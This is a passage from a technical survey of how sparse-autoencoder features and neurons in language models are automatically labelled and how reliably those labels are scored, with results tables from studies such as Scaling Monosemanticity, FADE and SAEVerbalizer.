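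Abstract features have no such list of tokens, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) needed another check when they studied the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, so these had no activity to label.

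"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), which studied features in Claude 3 Sonnet, used a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well texts matched the labels of four features. It plotted the ratings of about 1,000 activating texts per feature against the strength of the activation. The strongest activations of the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" were almost all on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The feature was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the sparse autoencoder had been trained only on text.

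Templeton and colleagues call this a test of specificity. In the terms defined earlier, it measures recall at each level of activation, because it takes texts on which the feature is active and checks whether the label covers them. It cannot measure how often the feature is inactive on texts about the bridge. The researchers also chose the four features for their straightforward meanings and did not present them as typical.

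A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming the feature after its strongest examples, because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is compatible with the ratings, since strong activations can be rare. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good label only above a high threshold, much as the image unit was labelled "horse" at a tight threshold and "brown" at a looser one.

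### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation took too much compute once there were millions of features to label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues replaced it with simpler questions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). A feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. A good label should let a reader tell active contexts from inactive ones, even if the reader can't predict exact values.

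- In detection, a language model reads the label and five short texts, and answers 1 or 0 for each according to whether the text should activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active.

For the label "American football positions, specifically the tight end", a text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1 in detection, and a text about the names of months should get a 0. In fuzzing, marking "tight end" in the Gronkowski text is correct, while marking "about" and "men" in a text about football coaches is wrong.

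Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive contexts. The active contexts included ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5. The costs below are their estimates for 100,000 features, with 100 contexts per feature.

| Score | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
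|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

(The cheaper form of simulation requires token probabilities that the providers of leading closed models do not release.)

The scores agree only partly. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection, and the correlation between fuzzing and detection was 0.73. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, at 0.69, versus 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

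Differences between one label's scores are often informative. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. It describes the active tokens well enough for them to be recognised when marked, but such verbs occur in so many sentences that it doesn't help identify the sentences that activate the feature. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation, because simulation requires predicting which part of the address activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

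A label can also have a good detection score but very low precision in ordinary text, for the same reason as with the Monarch butterfly unit. A judge that recognises 90 per cent of active contexts and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of inactive ones has an accuracy of 0.9 when tested on equal numbers of each. But if the feature is active in only one in 1,000 contexts in ordinary text, fewer than one in 100 of the contexts the judge accepts would activate it.

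### Examples from the whole activation range

Paulo and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the 40 short examples per feature that they gave to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. These are the median scores for features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random active contexts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
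| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The gain is small on average but can be large for a single feature. The explainer labelled one feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects when given only the top examples. When given examples from the full range of activations, it added cushions, zones and words such as "buff" and "Buffy" to the label, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

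Labels written from a feature's top examples sometimes score higher than labels written from examples across its full range of activation. For a feature about food and leftovers, the top examples made the theme clear, and the resulting label scored 0.89. Examples from the full range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. In general, labels from top examples were better at rejecting inactive contexts but worse at recognising weakly active ones. A researcher who scored these labels only on strong activations would not notice that weakness.

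Paulo and colleagues used labels and scores of this kind to compare features with neurons in larger models than before. They counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active at a token, which made the neurons easier to label.

| Model and units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
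| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Labels for neurons in Llama score little better than guessing. This supports using sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons more strongly than the earlier comparisons do, because the test covers weak activations and inactive contexts as well as the top examples.

A better explainer would probably not have raised the scores much. On 100 features, labels written by people scored about the same as labels written by Llama 3.1 70B in detection and fuzzing, and somewhat higher in simulation (0.36 against 0.29).

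### Public collections of labels

Writing labels this way costs about $200 per million features, which makes it affordable to label whole SAEs. Paulo and colleagues released labels for several SAEs of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with Neuronpedia, an online reference for looking up features and their activations. Bricken and colleagues had already put the features of 90 dictionaries online with their activating examples.

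Anyone who uses a collection of feature labels inherits its maker's choices, including the probing dataset. In a sample of 10 million tokens of web text, 15 per cent of the features in one large SAE of Gemma 2 9B were never active. On the Pile, which is closer to that SAE's training data, only 1 per cent were never active. A feature may therefore lack a label because the probing dataset doesn't contain what it responds to.

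### Familiar texts and easy negatives

Some test designs make labels look better than they are. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, had the language model Gemini Flash label 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs and then simulate their activations. Gemini did not see the true activations when simulating them, but it worked on the same texts it had used to write the labels. If all the texts that mention buffers happen to be about chemistry, the label "chemical buffers" gets a perfect score even if the feature responds to other kinds of buffer too, because the label is never tested on new texts.

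This matters less for their purpose, comparing three SAE designs, because all three had the same advantage. The correlations do not show how well the labels would predict activations on other texts. Even a randomly initialised SAE had an average correlation clearly above zero.

A label that is too broad can also pass a detection test when the inactive contexts are chosen at random, because almost none of them relate to the label. For example, the label "bridges" will pass for a feature that responds to only one bridge, because random texts rarely mention other bridges. Paulo and colleagues pointed this out themselves and suggested taking counterexamples from similar features.

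In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) write feature labels from one set of Wikipedia articles and test them on another. The explainer, the language model that writes the labels, reads up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B take turns as explainer and judge, so neither judges its own labels. Delisle and Tan use both random negatives and hard negatives, which are texts that leave the feature inactive but activate another feature with a similar direction.

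They report the AUC for distinguishing texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. The figures below are for labels written by Qwen. The first two columns cover 100 randomly chosen features per model, and the last covers the 100 features whose removal most harms the model's predictions.

| Model | Random features, random negatives | Random features, hard negatives | Most important features, random negatives |
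|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Across all eight models tested, hard negatives lowered the average AUC for random features from 0.79 to 0.68. With Mistral as the explainer, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Chance is 0.5, so the labels lost 30 to 40 per cent of their advantage over guessing. Many labels describe the right general topic but do not distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

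The last column shows that in GPT-2 and Qwen, the labels for the features that matter most to the model are close to useless, although Mistral's labels for the same GPT-2 features did better, with an AUC of 0.67. Delisle and Tan trace the problem to a few enormous activations that dominate these models. Each SAE they trained rebuilt these activations from a different set of features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second training run. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the AUC for GPT-2's most important features rose to 0.73 with Qwen's labels and 0.72 with Mistral's.

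Depending on the model, only 44 to 68 per cent of an SAE's features had a close match in another training run. Unlike a neuron, which is a fixed part of its network, a feature depends partly on the SAE's training. A label can therefore be accurate for a feature that another researcher's SAE, trained on the same model, does not contain.

### Features that ignore texts like their own examples

Hard negatives test a label against texts about other things, but a feature may also fail to respond to some texts that its label does describe. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts, mostly top examples, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

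This corresponds to the precision of a label, except that Tian and colleagues leave out the label and let the examples define what counts as similar. Because there is no label to be badly worded, a low score points to the feature itself. In early tests, adding automatically written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

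Most features had high sensitivity, which is the share of new texts written to resemble a feature's examples that activate the feature. In SAEs of Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 features, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94. But of 1,347 features in a larger SAE whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 (about one in 16) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

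To check that few of these failures were due to the new texts themselves, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. They rated 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, against 83 per cent of texts that did activate the feature.

The averages probably make SAEs in general look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the text was shortened, which removed 79 per cent of the features in the million-feature SAE. The remaining features are likely to be simpler than average.

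One known cause of misses is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. It arises when one concept is a special case of another, such as algebra and mathematics. Let m be the direction for mathematics and a the direction for whatever distinguishes algebra, both of length 1 and at right angles. On an algebra text the model's activations are m + a, and an SAE can rebuild them in two ways:

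- The mathematics feature contributes m and the algebra feature contributes a, each with an activation of 1. The penalty is 2α.
- The algebra feature points along m + a and does all the work. That vector has length √2, so the feature needs an activation of 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41α.

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training pushes the mathematics feature to be inactive on algebra. An SAE that uses separate directions to detect and to rebuild, as Anthropic's do, can learn this easily. If it detects mathematics with the direction m − a, the feature's activation is 1 on other mathematics and 0 on algebra.

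Suppose a feature activates on all mathematical text except algebra. The label "mathematics" fits every example that activates the feature, but if algebra makes up 30 per cent of mathematical text, the label's precision is only 0.7. The sensitivity test may not catch this, because a language model that sees no algebra among the examples may write none.

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as SAEs grow, to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million features. They saw the same decline in seven SAE designs, including one meant to fix problems of scale. Absorption would produce this pattern, since a larger SAE has room for more special cases, but they did not test whether it is the cause.

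This makes rare concepts harder to label, which weakens one reason for building larger SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports that Templeton and colleagues found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. It adds that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may need an SAE with a billion features. Muhamed and colleagues instead continued training an existing SAE on text about a single subject. After further training on physics, its features captured more rare physics terms than those of an SAE trained further on general text. The choice of text therefore affects which features an SAE has as well as how they are labelled.

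## What explanation scores measure

The same label can score well in fuzzing and badly in simulation. Anyone who relies on one of these scores needs to know which mistakes in the label would lower it, and whether it could be high for reasons unrelated to the label.

### One form for nineteen evaluations

Oikarinen and colleagues found that the evaluations in 19 studies of image and language models all compute a function s(a, c) of two lists. The list a holds the unit's activation on each input, and c holds how far the label applies to each input, according to whoever or whatever judges it.

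- When crowd workers look at a unit's top images, c holds the share of workers who say that an image fits the label, and s is recall.
- In Network Dissection, c comes from human outlines and s is IoU.
- In OpenAI's method, c holds the simulator's prediction for each token and s is correlation.

Writing the evaluations in this form let Oikarinen and colleagues compare 18 versions of the function s without changing the data or the judge.

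### Making a good label worse on purpose

Their two tests start from a label that fits the unit. In the missing-labels test, they change each 1 in c to 0 with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pet unit. In the extra-labels test, they add random inputs until the label covers twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal". Both changes make the label worse, so a sound score should fall.

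Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs and its label covers exactly those 100. The table lists AUC twice because it can measure how well the label predicts whether the unit is active, or how well the activation predicts whether the label applies. CoSy and the formula search by Bykov and colleagues use the second.

| Score | Correct label | Half the labels removed | Twice as many labels |
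|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUC, label predicts activity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| AUC, activation predicts label | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall doesn't penalize a label for covering extra inputs, and precision doesn't penalize it for missing some. Each AUC falls in both tests, but one of its two drops is tiny and gets smaller for rarer units. If a unit were active on only one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs its label covers would lower the first AUC by 0.0005, because the wrongly covered inputs would be a tiny fraction of the inactive ones. Many SAE features are at least that rare.

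Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in eight settings, with image and language models, and on simulated units with perfect labels. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units in every test. These are the results for real units. (AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold, and cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages.)

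| Score | Units whose score fell after labels were removed | Units whose score fell after labels were added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| AUC, label predicts activity | 95% | 59% | no |
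| AUC, activation predicts label | 53% | 100% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | no |

Correlation passes on an ordinary sample but fails on a top-and-random one, for which Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent of activations and 25 at random. With so few random inputs to show that a label is too broad, the score behaves much like recall. This explains how the labels that Huang and colleagues audited could have such high scores and such low F1.

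Scores based on generated images or texts, such as CoSy's, have the opposite bias and favour labels that are too narrow.

A second comparison used units with known labels, such as a classifier's output units. It scored every pairing of a unit with a label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (both 0.81). Recall reached 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Precision fails the missing-labels test but reached 0.80, almost as high as IoU, so a score with a known bias can still be useful for choosing between quite different labels.

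Random additions only roughly imitate a label that is too broad, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got nearly the same results. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for instance, passes but also depends on a unit's average activation. The tests also rely on the list c being correct, so they can't detect a poor judge or a probing dataset without cars.

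### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even a perfect score shows only that the label matches the unit's activity, which it could do in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They also used the models before any training. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features per SAE and to score the labels by fuzzing.

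In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's input tokens with random vectors, using a new vector each time a token occurred. Scores then fell close to chance.

The random-network control suggests that a label can score well by naming the word its feature responds to, since such a label is easy to write and mostly correct. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it gives the same word similar activations each time, and an SAE can turn that regularity into a feature. One feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B is active on the word "papers" in all its top examples, which concern abrasive papers, student essays and vehicle documents. Its label begins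 with the word "papers".

Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had a wide spread and a high score, and these are the best candidates for learned concepts. An average fuzzing score does not distinguish them from features for a single word.

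The near-equal scores undermine the common inference that an SAE with a high average score has found the concepts a model uses. They don't show that the labels are wrong or that SAEs find nothing that trained models have learned, and Heap and colleagues make neither claim.

### Random feature directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. Their SAEs, like Anthropic's, use separate directions for detecting and rebuilding. They tried three baselines:

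- Frozen decoder: the rebuilding directions keep their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the rebuilding directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the detecting directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the rebuilding directions.

The test used 200 features from each of these SAEs, which were trained on Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most, then used the label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of them did. With one widely used SAE design, accuracy was 0.90 after full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

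The 0.88 is less surprising given that a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. More importantly, a label describes the texts that activate a feature. The detecting directions determine which texts those are, and they were fully trained in both decoder baselines. Only the frozen-encoder baseline randomises what the labels describe, and its scores are much lower.

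However, the scores do not drop to zero, because a detecting direction set at random is still a random mixture of a trained model's activations. Annotators had already found patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated such mixtures in BERT.

The comparison does show that a good label score is poor evidence about the directions an SAE uses to rebuild activations. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in these activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

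### Scoring the same features again

Researchers also use label scores to compare SAE designs, which works only if the scores are repeatable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They aimed to score about 250 features per experiment, from SAEs of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures how exclusively a feature's strong activations fall on texts that fit the label. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of a finished label, one at a time.

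For each change they calculated a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and near 0 if one feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good. These are the results for Pythia.

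| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and detection scores barely change when an explanation is paraphrased. Fuzzing scores do change, which suggests that fuzzing partly measures wording. Which examples are drawn should matter as little as the wording, but this explained 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the design of the SAE explained less than 7 per cent. The design's largest share was 11 per cent, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus explained 50 per cent. For all four scores and both models, the pipeline choices together explained more of the variance than the SAE's design did.

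Some of the disagreement between corpora is legitimate, because a feature for programming terms should score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, two broad collections of general text, where specialised features are less likely to be the cause.

The finding weakens claims about single features most. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten top-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten on another about as much as expected by chance, so a researcher who picks the top-scoring features for closer study is picking them largely by luck.

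Comparisons of SAE designs use averages, which are steadier. If the draw affects each feature independently, its effect on an average over 250 features is about 16 times smaller than on one feature. A change of corpus can move all the scores together, though. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora, so a gap between two papers that used different corpora may have nothing to do with their SAEs. (The study used only one judge and one layer per model, and its variance estimates are approximate.)

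Averages also count every feature equally, a weakness that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out. In the SAEs it tested, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30 per cent. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more redundant. The paper proposes a score that accounts for each feature's share of the activation. Delisle and Tan had likewise found nearly useless labels on the most important features of some models.

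### Answers that need no label

A scorer can also infer the answers from the test itself. Chen examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that do not.

The program that builds the test uses different rules to mark tokens in activating and inactive texts. In an activating text, it marks each token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the text's maximum. In an inactive text, it marks a fixed number of random tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, so inactive texts have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. In one test, every inactive text has two marks and every activating text has one, so anybody who counts the marks can get all 25 answers right.

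On 1,001 stored tests, a rule that only counts marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The rule has an unfair advantage because it needs to know the fixed number in advance. A version that worked from the marks alone scored 0.902 on 500 new features, while the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of tests from Gemma, the comparison was inconclusive. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code.

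OpenAI's simulation scores have a related weakness. Knowing which five excerpts are the top ones is enough to beat GPT-4's simulator. Chen calculated the highest score possible from knowledge about whole texts alone. A predictor that gives every token in a text that text's true mean activation has an average correlation of 0.288 on 400 of OpenAI's neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 did not have those means, so this doesn't prove that it took a shortcut, but a score of 0.160 could come entirely from recognising active texts, without identifying which words in them matter. A label that names the subject of the top texts can legitimately raise the score this way, but a reader can't tell from the total how much comes from recognising texts.

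Llama 3.1 70B, acting as a judge, was evidently not counting the marks. Chen rebuilt the tests so that inactive texts had the same pattern of marks as activating ones. The score from counting marks then fell to 0.499, which is chance, but Llama's score changed by only 0.001.

On 49 features, Chen found no clear sign that clues of this kind changed which features scored highest, so the study does not show that published rankings are wrong. But this result is only weak evidence that the clues leave rankings unchanged, because the same test also missed a clue that Chen had planted in half the features.

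Scores can still reflect the label when the test has no such clues. For the same 49 features, Chen cut passages from ordinary web text at random points, so that a token's position did not help predict the activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, then predicted the activations from the labels. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it used the real labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. Most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within a passage. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones.

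Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new draws. Both take little compute compared with training an SAE, and a shuffled-label control takes no more compute than scoring the labels a second time.

### Separating bad labels from bad features

A low score has at least two possible causes. The label may be poor, or the feature may have no theme that a label could capture. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores to tell these causes apart.

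- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the label. The score is high if these activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates ordinary texts, taken from different levels of activation, for how well they fit the label. The score is high if those that fit have higher activations than those that do not.
- Purity: this uses the same ratings, but penalises strong activations on texts that do not fit. It is the average precision over all possible activation thresholds.
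- Faithfulness: the researchers scale the feature's activation up and down while the model writes, and a language model checks how often the concept appears in the results.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. Faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of texts that express the concept when the feature is switched off and R is the highest share at any setting. If R₀ is 10 per cent and R is 55 per cent, faithfulness is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

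Clarity is closest to precision, and purity to recall. For example, one feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was labelled just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because its strong activations fell on texts that mention belts. Clarity was low because a language model asked for texts about belts mostly writes about clothing. This feature only needs a more detailed label. For another feature, the label described the main theme correctly but purity was low, and Puri and colleagues conclude that the feature is polysemantic.

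That second diagnosis is less certain, because low purity shows that the feature also responds to things outside the label, but a longer label might have covered them. Puri and colleagues accept a feature with several unrelated themes as long as its label includes them all. The scores also rely on the assumptions that a concept is either present or absent in a text, and that a feature is much more active when the concept is present.

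They used the scores to check labels for Llama 3.1 8B written by an explainer whose developers had tuned it for high simulation scores. Many of the labels had low purity. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores scored only slightly higher than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured language instead of free sentences, later adopted all four scores.

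### Finding the intruder

The other way to separate the feature from its label is to leave the label out. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test, in which a judge sees five short texts and picks the odd one out. Four activate the feature about equally strongly. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. The researchers mark the active tokens in the four and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. A judge who guessed at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

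The researchers took the intruder test themselves on 56 features from SAEs of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time when the texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though its scores were usually lower. A version that takes less compute, which compares the texts by their vectors from a small language model, matched the human results much less closely.

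A feature can therefore have a theme that people recognise even if no explainer has put it into words. The test does not measure how often the feature fails to activate on texts with that theme, because it only uses texts on the theme that do activate the feature. A feature from a random network that responds to a single word would probably pass as well, since four texts with "papers" marked are easy to tell from a fifth without it.

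Paulo and Belrose also used the test to see whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. This time all five texts activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly. If the theme were the same at every strength, a judge could only guess. When four texts had the strongest activations and the intruder had one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51 per cent of the time. When most of the texts had weak activations, it never did better than chance. The strongest examples therefore seem to have something in common that the weakest ones lack.

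## Descriptions from outputs and from the activations themselves, from 2024

A label written from top-activating examples describes what those examples have in common. It leaves out how the unit affects the network's output and anything the unit encodes that the examples don't show. OpenAI had acknowledged the first gap, and interventions by Huang and colleagues had confirmed it. From 2024 on, researchers turned to two other kinds of evidence. One was the words that a unit makes the model more likely to write. The other was the unit's direction, or a whole activation vector, which they fed to a language model trained to describe it.

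### Labels from the words a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

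They propose two ways to find the words a feature promotes. The first, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction v and treats it as if it were the model's final activation:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An explainer writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, runs it again with the feature held at a high value, and averages the change in each token's score. The explainer then reads the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

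VocabProj needs only a single matrix multiplication and no probing dataset, so its labels cannot change with the corpus the way the labels for BERT's neuron 221 did. However, both methods can describe only what the model's tokens can express. For instance, a feature that tracks position in a line may not promote any particular word.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for features and neurons from four language models in two ways:

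- In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones. The label passes if the first five activate the unit more on average.
- In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model continues prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random units. The label passes if a judge can use it to pick the right set of texts out of the three. Guessing succeeds a third of the time.

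Labels from top-activating examples did better on the input test, and labels from promoted words did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels based on all the evidence combined generally beat those from any single method on both tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain over the best single method was 6 to 10 percentage points.

Combining descriptions therefore helps, but the input test is lenient. A label passes however small the difference in activation, so a label that is much too broad will often pass. Neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so even a random label for one should pass about half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suspect that long labels have an advantage, because they give the language model more chances to write a sentence containing an activating word.

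The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In the other 59, the input label alone would have left something out. The output label was a more general version of the input label in 23 of these, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together in another 23, and they had no clear relation in 13.

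Output labels can also help activate "dead" features, which are never active on the probing dataset. For each of 1,850 such features, the researchers built 1,600 prompts from the promoted tokens and the labels. Of the features from the residual stream, 62 per cent became active on at least one prompt, compared with 9 per cent of those from MLP layers. The written labels contributed little to this result. Sentences composed from them activated 12 per cent of the features that became active, while texts consisting of one promoted token activated 73 per cent.

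### Explainers that learn from scores

Choi and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Transluce, tried to improve labels based on activating examples. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Choi's team wrote several descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one with the highest simulation score. Fine-tuning an explainer on descriptions selected this way can also teach it to write high-scoring labels at the first attempt.

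The selected labels scored highest on the input test, above even the combined ones, but promoted words still gave better results on the output test. Selecting labels by score cannot add evidence that is missing from the examples. It also favours labels with errors that the score does not detect, such as the low purity that Puri and colleagues found in labels of this kind.

### Labels from a direction alone

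VocabProj reads a feature's direction with a fixed matrix. A verbalizer is a language model that learns to do the reading. In August 2026, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to label an SAE feature from the direction it uses to rebuild activations. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, the researchers add the feature's direction v to the activations h at several positions in the prompt:

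h′ = h + α · n · v/‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α = 0.2 sets the strength. Training adjusts only the layers above this point. The verbalizer never receives an example text that activates the feature.

Its training data are features paired with their labels on Neuronpedia. A language model first removed labels that were vague or poorly supported by the examples, and features whose examples had no coherent pattern. The researchers then measured how often the verbalizer's label agreed with Neuronpedia's for features outside the training set, again using a language model as judge. These are the results for the largest verbalizer, which has 27 billion parameters.

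| Training pairs | Agreement, same filter as in training | Agreement, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% |

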